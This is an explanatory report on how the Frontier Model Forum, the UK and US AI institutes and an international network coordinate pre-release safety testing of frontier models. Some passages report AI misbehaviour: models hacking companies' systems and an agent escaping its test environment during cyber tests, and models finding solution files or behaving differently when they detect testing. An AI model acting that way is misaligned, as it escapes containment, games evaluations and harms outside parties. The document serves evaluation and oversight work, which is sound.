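# The Frontier Model Forum and AI safety institutes as venues for coordinating frontier safety testing

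## What the Forum and the institutes are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. The few companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test new ones before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping a novice make a chemical weapon or breaking into a water company's computers. The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) and AI safety institutes both try to coordinate this testing. The Forum is a non-profit that leading developers founded in 2023 and fund through membership fees. AI safety institutes are government bodies that evaluate advanced models and develop evaluation methods. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which began in 2023 under other names.

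### Why testing needs coordination

In the autumn of 2023, when the British government was setting up the first of these institutes, most evaluations of advanced AI models took place inside the companies that had built them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which laid out the new body's purpose, said that as a result, developers worked to no common standard of quality or consistency, and nobody outside a company could verify its results. For example, two developers could issue identical reports that their models give little useful help with a dangerous pathogen, even if one had tested its model with hard laboratory questions for several weeks and the other had used a short multiple-choice quiz.

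Companies also lack some of the knowledge that the tests require. A developer does not usually know what a state's weapons scientists know, so it may struggle to tell a harmless answer about a nerve agent from a dangerous one. Developers do test their own models for biological and cyber risks, so the UK government overstated the point when it said that national security evaluations need such sensitive knowledge that only governments can run them. The claim is more plausible for the last step, judging how much an answer would help a real attacker.

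Rival developers see little of one another's results beyond what each publishes. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what they can exchange, and the UK government offered its institute as a possible go-between. The legal difficulty remained in 2026, when Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on which security information they may share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

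The British paper was making the case for a new public body, which is a reason to read its diagnosis with some care. But the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own organisation, has since described much the same problem. Late in 2026 it released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that without a common method, organisations may judge the same jailbreak differently and struggle to compare their findings.

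### Evaluations and the terms around them

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 questions on topics such as synthesis procedures, where the same knowledge could be used for legitimate chemistry or for poisoning someone. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally got half of the dual-use questions right, and the best got about 67%, which measures what they can do. The test also showed what they tend to do, since they answered most of the questions that they identified as having a possible harmful use.

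Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to a model to stop harmful use. Because they limit what someone can make the model do, a tester may want to try the same model without them to learn how dangerous the underlying ability is, and with them to learn how much of that ability an attacker could reach.

Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, attempts and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A tester who allows one attempt and no software tools will often record a lower score than one who allows ten attempts and a full set of tools on the same questions. A low score can therefore result from a weak test or a harmless model. In 2023 the UK government listed the "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate a system, among its research problems.

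Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before release, while the developer can still add safeguards or delay. Developers report their own results in a system card, a document that sets out a model's capabilities, risks and test results. Meserole told Congress that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of cybersecurity exercises. That result came from Anthropic's system card. The finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) came from an evaluation by UK AISI, a government tester. Because the two results come from different testers using different tasks, they cannot be used to compare Mythos with GPT-5.5.

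### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint statement, which appeared as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, gave it four objectives. One of them, supporting applications of AI to problems such as climate change and cancer detection, has since dropped out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now lists three mandates:

- to identify best practices and support the development of standards for frontier AI safety and security;
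- to advance the science of the subject;
- to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information about it.

The Forum's part in testing has mostly been to write guidance, pay for research and give its members a channel for confidential information, rather than to run tests on models itself. Its founders had promised in 2023 to help "enable independent, standardized evaluations", starting with a public library of evaluations and benchmarks. The Forum concentrates on large-scale risks to public safety, above all from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks. It is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations. Representatives of the member companies make up its board, and it has a policy against lobbying.

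The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* describes four technical workstreams. AI-Bio brings together biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies every two months to discuss threats, evaluations, safeguards and thresholds, which are the levels of capability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger protection. AI-Cyber does similar work on cyberattacks. AI Security deals with protecting models, and the computers that hold them, from intruders. The fourth covers frontier AI frameworks, the policies in which each developer sets out how it will manage the most severe risks from its models. The Forum has since added a fifth, AI-Nuclear, according to its website.

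Membership in the Forum depends partly on what counts as a frontier model, and the Forum has changed its definition. In 2023 the founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. No model could meet that definition literally for long, because once released it would be one of the most advanced existing models. Under the current definition, a general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on a range of ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. A model released in December 2026 could therefore qualify even if it performed worse than several rivals released that spring. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broad to admit more companies that could contribute.

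The other conditions concern conduct. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company must

- show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale;
- acknowledge in public that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks;
- show that it has safety reviews which can delay or suspend a release;
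- show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations;
- take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years.

These conditions require a company to have a process, but they don't oblige it to pass a particular evaluation, give its models to another member for testing, or accept anyone else's verdict. Amazon and Meta met them in May 2024. In June 2026, Meserole listed the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Agreements among these six don't cover frontier work at other companies, such as Elon Musk's xAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

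### The British and American institutes

The British prime minister announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, and the government published its functions a week later. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), the responsible minister's letter to a parliamentary committee, records both events. The institute replaced a temporary body, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its three functions were to develop and run evaluations, do basic safety research, and help information move between companies, governments and researchers. The government said the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would not be responsible for release decisions.

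On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's press release, tied the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the same press release, which ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023, one of the four areas that the institute expected to evaluate first had included biased outputs and effects on democracy.

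Another of those four areas, the possibility that people lose control of an AI system, remained. In a statement to Parliament ten days after the renaming, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government described risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and called the institute critical to dealing with both. It also promised tests of models from any country, whether open or closed. In July 2026, the government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, as it broke up the science and technology department that had housed the institute (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*).

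The US AI Safety Institute was also set up in 2023, under President Biden, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into CAISI, a deeper change than the one in Britain. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticised "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and made the centre industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. CAISI was to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It has to work with the defence and energy departments and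 the intelligence agencies on anything that requires classified information.

The statement gave CAISI some jobs that are not in UK AISI's founding paper. CAISI was to assess the systems of America's adversaries for weaknesses and hidden functions, follow the state of international AI competition, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The risks listed in the statement do not include loss of control. The natural common ground for the two institutes is therefore cyber, biological and chemical risk.

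CAISI has since changed its name again. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By late October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It remains at NIST and still works on testing methods. In November 2026 it asked for public comments on a draft about how to measure uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows (NIST, 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*). Nearly all of the centre's published work appeared before this latest change, under the name CAISI or the original one.

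### The International Network

In November 2024 ten governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to build a shared scientific understanding of how to measure and evaluate advanced AI. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The British science and technology department (DSIT) attributed the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in its release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute, the American institute and the network all dropped the word "safety" from their names within ten months.

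The network's members exchange knowledge about evaluation methods so that they can settle on similar practices. This aim is in some tension with the US position, because CAISI's June 2025 instructions also included helping to secure US dominance of international AI standards.

### The jobs that coordination consists of

For cars, one American agency does much of the work that frontier models would need. As an Associated Press report points out in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the data, shares it with the public and prescribes national standards. No single body has that role for frontier models. The work divides into six jobs, which different organisations do to different degrees:

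- Agree on methods: which risks to test for, with what tasks and how much elicitation, and which results should cause concern.
- Get access: an outside tester needs the model, preferably before release and sometimes without its safeguards, and under a voluntary arrangement the developer decides whether to provide it.
- Run the tests, which takes skilled staff, computing power and, for weapons, knowledge that few people may hold.
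- Share findings with those who can use them, including findings that would be dangerous to publish in full.
- Compare developers, through cross-developer testing: the same evaluation, under the same conditions, on models from different companies.
- Act on the results, by strengthening safeguards, delaying a release or changing the rules. The Forum's mandates include no power over its members' releases, and the UK government kept such decisions out of its institute's hands from the start.

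## Agreeing on what to test and how

The Forum and the institutes have each published guidance on how to test frontier models. The Forum's guidance mostly describes what its six members already do. The institutes' guidance developed from a draft that CAISI opened to public comment in January 2026, and it is written more for outside evaluators than for developers.

### The Forum's briefs and reports

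The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list has 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026. The Forum sometimes publishes a brief in preparation for a report. In February 2025, for example, it published a brief on thresholds, followed in June by a full report on the same subject.

The material comes from discussions in the Forum's workstreams, and experts review each text before publication. The Forum explains in its description of the *AI-Cyber Workstream* that experts review texts on cyber topics partly because careless publication could create a security risk. The reports usually attribute a practice to "some developers" or "many developers", so readers often can't tell which companies follow it.

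The report that deals most directly with testing is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). It covers tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for advanced cyberattacks, and for autonomous AI research. The Forum describes three common kinds of assessment:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than a model that the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer can infer that the new one is safe enough too. Most of these benchmarks run automatically, so the work takes days.
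- A bottleneck assessment looks for a particular skill that experts believe would-be attackers lack. If the missing skill is laboratory work, testers check whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results are worrying.
- A threat simulation assessment acts out a large part of an attack with harmless substitutes. Novices might attempt the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with the model and some without, so that testers can measure how much it raises their success rate. The Forum considers these studies too expensive to run for every model.

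A developer will usually start with benchmarks and move to more demanding methods if benchmarks can't rule out danger. But benchmarks can only rule it out for a model that is weaker than, or about equal to, something already judged safe. Frontier developers generally hope to release a model that beats all its predecessors. Such a model needs a bottleneck assessment or a threat simulation, and the methods for those are less settled. The Forum found no consensus on how to turn the result of a threat simulation into an estimate of real-world risk.

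Each developer compares its results with the thresholds in its own frontier AI framework. A typical threshold is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using a CBRN weapon. Converting such a threshold into a test score takes judgement. The Forum suggests human experts as a natural reference point. If novices using a model still do much worse than a PhD-level virologist on the key technical tasks, the model has probably not removed the bottleneck. This reasoning depends on an assumption, which the Forum states but doesn't defend, that people well below expert level would not pose an unacceptable risk.

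One of the Forum's more definite recommendations is that developers keep "assessment-only models with reduced safety restrictions" rather than test only the public version, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Elsewhere the Forum leaves the choice of method open, saying that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid." The six companies therefore share a vocabulary and a rough order of work, but each still picks its own benchmarks and passing scores. The Forum also concedes that developers may run and score the same benchmark inconsistently.

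Developers also decide when to test. The Forum advises testing the version that will go on sale, or one very similar, because nobody can yet reliably predict how a model's abilities will change between an earlier snapshot and the final version. But it accepts that a developer may begin a limited release before finishing its own tests if early results suggest little risk.

Five of the 18 briefs are about biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold. But a model that crosses it only "may" require further action, which leaves much to the developer's discretion. Another brief sorts the information from biological evaluations into what companies should tell the public, what they should tell only trusted experts, and what they should keep private. In its annual report, the Forum describes that scheme as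 preliminary thinking among its members.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) was the Frontier Model Forum's first report on a single type of risk. All six members name advanced cyber threats as a key risk in their published frameworks, but the Forum says thresholds for them can be hard to set. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps both defenders and attackers, and a developer has to weigh both effects. In 2025 the Forum also warned that "capture the flag" tests, in which a model hunts for hidden text in deliberately vulnerable systems, reflect only limited aspects of real cyber threats. CyBench consists of such tests, and it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models because Mythos completed them all.

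The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outsiders can check a developer's work. An assessor may repeat a developer's test, especially when the result was close. For instance, if a developer reports that its model falls just short of a threshold for autonomous AI research, the assessor could rerun the tests behind that result. An assessor may also examine whether a test measures the right thing, since questions about pathogens might measure only general knowledge of microbiology. Other assessors bring their own methods, or expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum leaves each company to decide when an outside assessment is appropriate and how deep it should go. It acknowledges that its members often want different things from assessors, and that results are hard to compare because the field has no technical standards for these evaluations.

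### The institutes' guidance

CAISI released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, or NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. An automated benchmark is a set of tasks scored by software, often another language model. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI called the practices preliminary and said it hoped for voluntary adoption. It asked commenters which practices were already established and which were only emerging.

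The comment period lasted 60 days. A group of civil rights and civil society organisations welcomed the effort in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and proposed ways to strengthen and expand it. The Forum has commented publicly on several other NIST documents but lists no comment on this one.

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University objected more specifically that CAISI's draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. The same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under the same conditions. Between early 2024 and late 2025, newer models became steadily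 more accurate but only marginally more reliable.

The International Network was working on the same subject. CAISI hosted its San Diego meeting, which also included people from industry, and the Network published the outcome in February 2026 in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed on eight points that few people in the field would dispute. For example, evaluators should say what an evaluation is for, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, include estimates of uncertainty, and consider how a model performs in different languages.

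The questions that the meeting left open are more revealing:

- Do evaluators need a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to harm?
- What should they prioritise when money, staff and time are short?
- How much should they publish about methods that bring out dangerous abilities?
- How flexible should a template for evaluation reports be?
- How should they test a complete AI system, as opposed to the model inside it?

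According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the preliminary consensus reflected many of the efforts of CAISI, the American centre, including the January draft, and CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network.

In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which gives guidance from ten governments. It takes three design principles from the American draft, then no more than six months old: evaluators should make results comparable, keep test conditions close to real use, and control costs.

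The Network says evaluators should always mark different models' answers in the same way so that results are comparable. They don't always have to prompt the models in the same way, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model can do. If a language model does the marking, evaluators should check a representative sample of its marks against human judgement.

The Network also warns that automated scores can mislead in several ways. A model may search for the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment. It may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. The company that hosts the model may be running a degraded version, so the Network recommends comparing a small trial run with published scores before going further.

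The document's scope is narrow for frontier safety. It is for third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks, mostly to test capability. The Network left out tests of safeguards, agents that use tools over many steps, assessments that need expert judges, and studies of uplift. The guidance therefore suits the benchmarks in a relative capability assessment much better than a threat simulation or a cyber range. Some of these gaps may close. CAISI, under its new name, is taking comments on its uplift draft until 22 February 2027, according to NIST. The Network plans to give particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

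### Elicitation in the two sets of guidance

Elicitation is a good test of how far the Forum's guidance and the Network's agree, because both cover it in some detail.

| | Forum, April 2025 | International Network, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of effort | What relevant attackers would realistically achieve, with a margin for later techniques | Whatever suits the purpose of the evaluation |
| Safeguards | Keep a version of the model that refuses less | Record whether safeguards are on or off, and justify the choice |
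| Test questions | Check that the model did not train on them | Consider the same risk, and use separate questions for tuning and for the final score |
| Number of attempts | No figure | No figure, but record the choice and the scoring rule |

Under the Forum's approach, testers should try about as hard as the relevant attackers would, and allow for the better prompts and tools that people often discover in the months after a release. This gives testers a basis for deciding when to stop, which the Network's guidance lacks. But testers have to partly guess attackers' budgets, so two developers could in good faith settle on very different amounts of effort.

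The Network concentrates on procedure, and its firmest rule is to keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used for the reported score. If an evaluator keeps adjusting the prompt until a model does well on the 600 questions in DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry test, some of the improvement will come from wording that happens to suit those questions and would not help with new ones. Under the Network's rule of thumb, the evaluator would use about five questions for exploration and 450 for tuning, and would report only the score on the remaining 145, which the evaluator should not look at until the tuning is over. The Forum's report has no equivalent rule.

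Some of the contrast comes from the intended readers. A developer can make a version of its own model that refuses less, but an outside evaluator usually has to use what the developer provides. The Network can therefore ask only for a record of the safeguards and of any attempts to get round them.

Neither the Forum nor the Network fixes the number of attempts a model gets at a task, and that number alone can change a result substantially. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 65%. With 22 attempts, that chance passes 90%. A tester who allows one attempt will report 10%, while a tester who allows ten and counts any success (a scoring rule called pass@10) will report 65%. Both are reporting honestly on the same model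 and task. If a developer's threshold were 50%, the model would cross it with ten attempts but not with one.

Which figure matters more depends on the attack. A hacker can often tell at once whether a break-in has worked and can try again with little effort, so the higher figure is closer to the real danger. Someone following a laboratory procedure may spend weeks on each attempt and have no way of knowing which of ten sets of instructions is right, so the single-attempt figure is probably the better guide. The Forum's principle of matching the attacker supports this distinction but doesn't include numbers. The Network's rules on reporting would at least let a reader see that 10% and 65% could describe the same model.

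The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent. A different model might average 10% across a benchmark because it always solves the same tenth of the tasks and none of the rest. Ten attempts at each task would leave its score at 10%. One run of each task can't distinguish this model from one that has a 10% chance of solving any task, which is a good argument for the repeated runs that the Princeton researchers wanted. The Network recommends several runs per task, but like CAISI it lets evaluators weigh them against the budget.

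### Effects on practice

There is little evidence that either set of guidance has changed what developers do. Much of the Forum's advice matches developers' practice, largely because it was drawn from that practice. All six members had published their frameworks before the Forum wrote its report on capability assessments. Two of the report's examples of bottleneck tests, which compare models with human experts on virology and biological weapons questions, come from system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic had already issued. The Forum also drew on earlier papers by the British and American institutes, so its guidance and theirs are not fully independent.

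Among governments, the clearest case of adoption is the Network's use of the American draft. Both documents are voluntary for developers, and neither includes a way to check who follows it. European rules may eventually give such guidance more force. As the Network points out, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and a developer that has signed the code could use the Network's procedures to show that its evaluations meet this requirement. But the requirement is older than the Network's document, so it isn't evidence of the document's influence.

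Arguably, consensus documents only record what everyone already does. The Forum comes close to conceding this when it calls its account of capability assessments a "snapshot" of current practices. The company representatives on its board have little reason to approve recommendations their own companies don't meet. The Network's advice that evaluations should have a clear purpose is also easy to follow.

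The objection is weaker against the more technical rules. The Network describes tuning and reporting on the same questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. If it is that common, a rule against it would require many evaluators to change their practice. Writing down ordinary practice also has some value because it gives outsiders a standard to hold developers to. If a system card shows that a company tested only the version of a model that refuses harmful requests, or doesn't mention how many attempts the model had, readers can now cite guidance from the company's own association or from ten governments.

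The Network has made less progress on questions where evaluators disagree. After it listed its open questions in February, three members each published a paper on one of them, according to UK AISI. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, but withholding sensitive details such as datasets on weapons. France's advised evaluators with few resources to work out which decision a test will inform, and to begin with light tests. The Network's joint document, completed the same month as the Seoul meeting, still treats what evaluators with few resources should prioritise as an open question.

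## How institutes get access to unreleased models

An outside evaluator needs the developer's help to test a model before release. The British and American institutes get it through voluntary agreements. Since August 2026 the US government has also had a separate framework for models with advanced hacking abilities, which it has refused to publish. How much a government can learn by either route depends on what the developer hands over.

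### The choices behind access

The developer first chooses which version of the model to share. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An institute that receives an early checkpoint can start testing sooner, but further training may make the released model more capable, in which case the results will understate the danger. The Forum's advice to test a near-final version therefore makes sense for outside testers too, but such a version usually exists only shortly before launch.

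Institutes have little time to test a model before its release, and limits on use can reduce how much testing they fit in. Suppose an institute wants a model to attempt 100 hacking tasks ten times each, and each attempt takes two hours, for a total of 2,000 hours. If the developer lets the institute run 20 copies of the model at once, the test takes just over four days. With two copies it takes about six weeks, which is longer than most testers are likely to get.

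The developer also has to decide what to do about two safeguards, filters and the model's trained refusals. Filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, so the developer can switch them off for a single tester. Refusals come from training, so removing them requires making a different version of the model. If an institute gets a model with the filters off but the refusals intact, the model may still refuse to answer questions about nerve agents, and the testers won't learn whether it could have answered them.

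Most outside testers work through an interface, which means that they send the model prompts and receive its replies. A developer can offer more than this:

- The model's reasoning, the working that it writes out before it answers, may show that it suspects a test.
- Permission to train the model further lets testers find out how easily an attacker could strip out the refusals.
- The weights, the numbers that make up the model, allow testers to run, inspect and alter it however they like.

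Model weights are also what a thief would want most. A developer that shares them with an institute has to trust the institute's security as much as its own, so it has good reason to offer access through an interface instead.

The next choice is where to run the tests. If an institute sends secret questions about weapons to a developer's servers, the developer may be able to read them. Moving the model to a classified government system protects the questions but exposes the model to more people. Software may ease this problem. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for working with data or models their owners want to keep private.

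The test environment also has to contain the model. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI reported that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). An institute runs the same kind of risk when it tests the hacking skills of a model without safeguards.

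The developer and the institute also need to agree on confidentiality rules. An unreleased model can reveal a company's launch plans and technical progress, so the developer will want to limit whom the testers can tell. Strict limits make it easier for the developer to hand over the model, but they can also prevent the institute from warning another government or the public about what it finds.

### CAISI's agreements

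The American institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes these as building on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding.

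CAISI thus had agreements with five developers, including xAI, which doesn't belong to the Forum. The announcement doesn't mention Amazon or Meta, which do.

The agreements let the government evaluate models before the public can use them, and also cover assessments after release and other research. CAISI said in May that it had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. This is the best available measure of how much access the centre has had, but developers may have submitted fewer than 40 models before launch, because the count could include assessments after release and repeated tests of the same model.

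CAISI also evaluates some models that it can obtain without an agreement. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and it later assessed another, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released on 16 June. An institute can get the deepest form of access to such models without permission, but only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw them. For closed models, the agreements let the institute start earlier, but it has to negotiate how deep its access will be.

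CAISI said developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can thoroughly evaluate capabilities and risks relevant to national security. That goes further than giving the government early access to a commercial product. In other evaluations, CAISI presumably tested models with more of their safeguards in place, so a reader who sees a low score would need to know which kind of evaluation produced it.

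The agreements also support testing in classified environments. CAISI's job is to lead unclassified evaluations, so this provision matters mainly for its work with other agencies. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. A developer that signs with CAISI may therefore be giving other agencies access to its model as well.

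CAISI's announcement didn't specify a minimum number of days, a right to the final version, or access to weights. It described the agreements as flexible enough to allow a fast response to new advances in AI. That flexibility is useful when a model needs an unfamiliar test, but it also means that two developers with CAISI agreements could provide quite different access.

### The British arrangements

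UK AISI has depended on developers' consent from the start. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed that governments should be able to test their models before and after release. This was a political commitment, and the institute still had to arrange the details with each company. By the end of 2024, it had worked with the American institute to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

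In September 2025, OpenAI said it had supported the British testers' work on safeguards by giving them versions of its models that didn't refuse harmful requests, along with unreleased safeguard designs. Anthropic said the same month that it had given them several configurations, ranging from no safeguards to the full set, and internal documents about how the safeguards worked. Comparing configurations lets testers work out which layer stopped an attack, whereas someone attacking the public product sees only that the attack failed.

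UK AISI has therefore had early access to some models and in-depth knowledge of the safeguards. Neither company committed to a fixed number of days for every new model, so, as in the United States, the developer could offer less next time. By contrast, EU law gives the European Commission the power to demand access to general-purpose models.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the defence department's electronic intelligence agency) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a new process for the most capable models. The order gives NIST, which houses CAISI, only a consultative role and does not name CAISI.

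The process begins with a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches a certain threshold on it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others. Biological and chemical risks don't count toward the threshold, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would stay below it.

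The order also called for a voluntary framework through which developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

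The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, about two months before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still comply with the order.

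The length of this period was disputed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares the signed order with a May draft that the administration rejected, which allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14. Thirty days is probably enough for a large set of automated hacking tasks if the developer allows enough copies of the model to run at once, but it would be tight for a test that requires recruiting people and watching them work.

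| | CAISI's agreements | The framework, as the order describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Capabilities and risks relevant to national security | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Timing | Before and after public release; no fixed period announced | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Safeguards | Often reduced or removed | No rule |
| Setting | Classified testing possible | Classified benchmark; cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements for access |
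| Confidentiality | Terms not in the announcement | Nondisclosure and intellectual property requirements |

Under the order, this process cannot be read as a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, but a company may find it hard to refuse in practice. TechTarget notes that it is unclear how voluntary the arrangement will be for firms that work with federal agencies or are bidding for government contracts. A company that wants to sell to the government has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the order sets no penalty for refusing.

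### A framework that nobody outside can read

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the administration had finalised the tests. According to Rozen, the official did not immediately tell Reuters which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the White House had also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would begin to use it.

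Some companies knew more about the tests than others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before to discuss them and his company's upcoming models, and the White House invited Anthropic to a meeting on 4 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies that have read the rules can plan launches around them, but smaller ones have to guess whether their next model will qualify.

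Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. The government then produced 132 pages of records but redacted nearly everything of interest, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

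The two sides agreed that month on what the government would look for. On 30 October the administration nevertheless declined to produce the key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found. The most informative thing it released was an index of them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. One record is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI developers naming trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

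Those messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was already clearing partners about five weeks before the date on the framework. The government said it took the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the national cyber director's office. It seems likely that developers proposed customers and officials decided which of them could have the model early. The index doesn't identify the developers or models involved.

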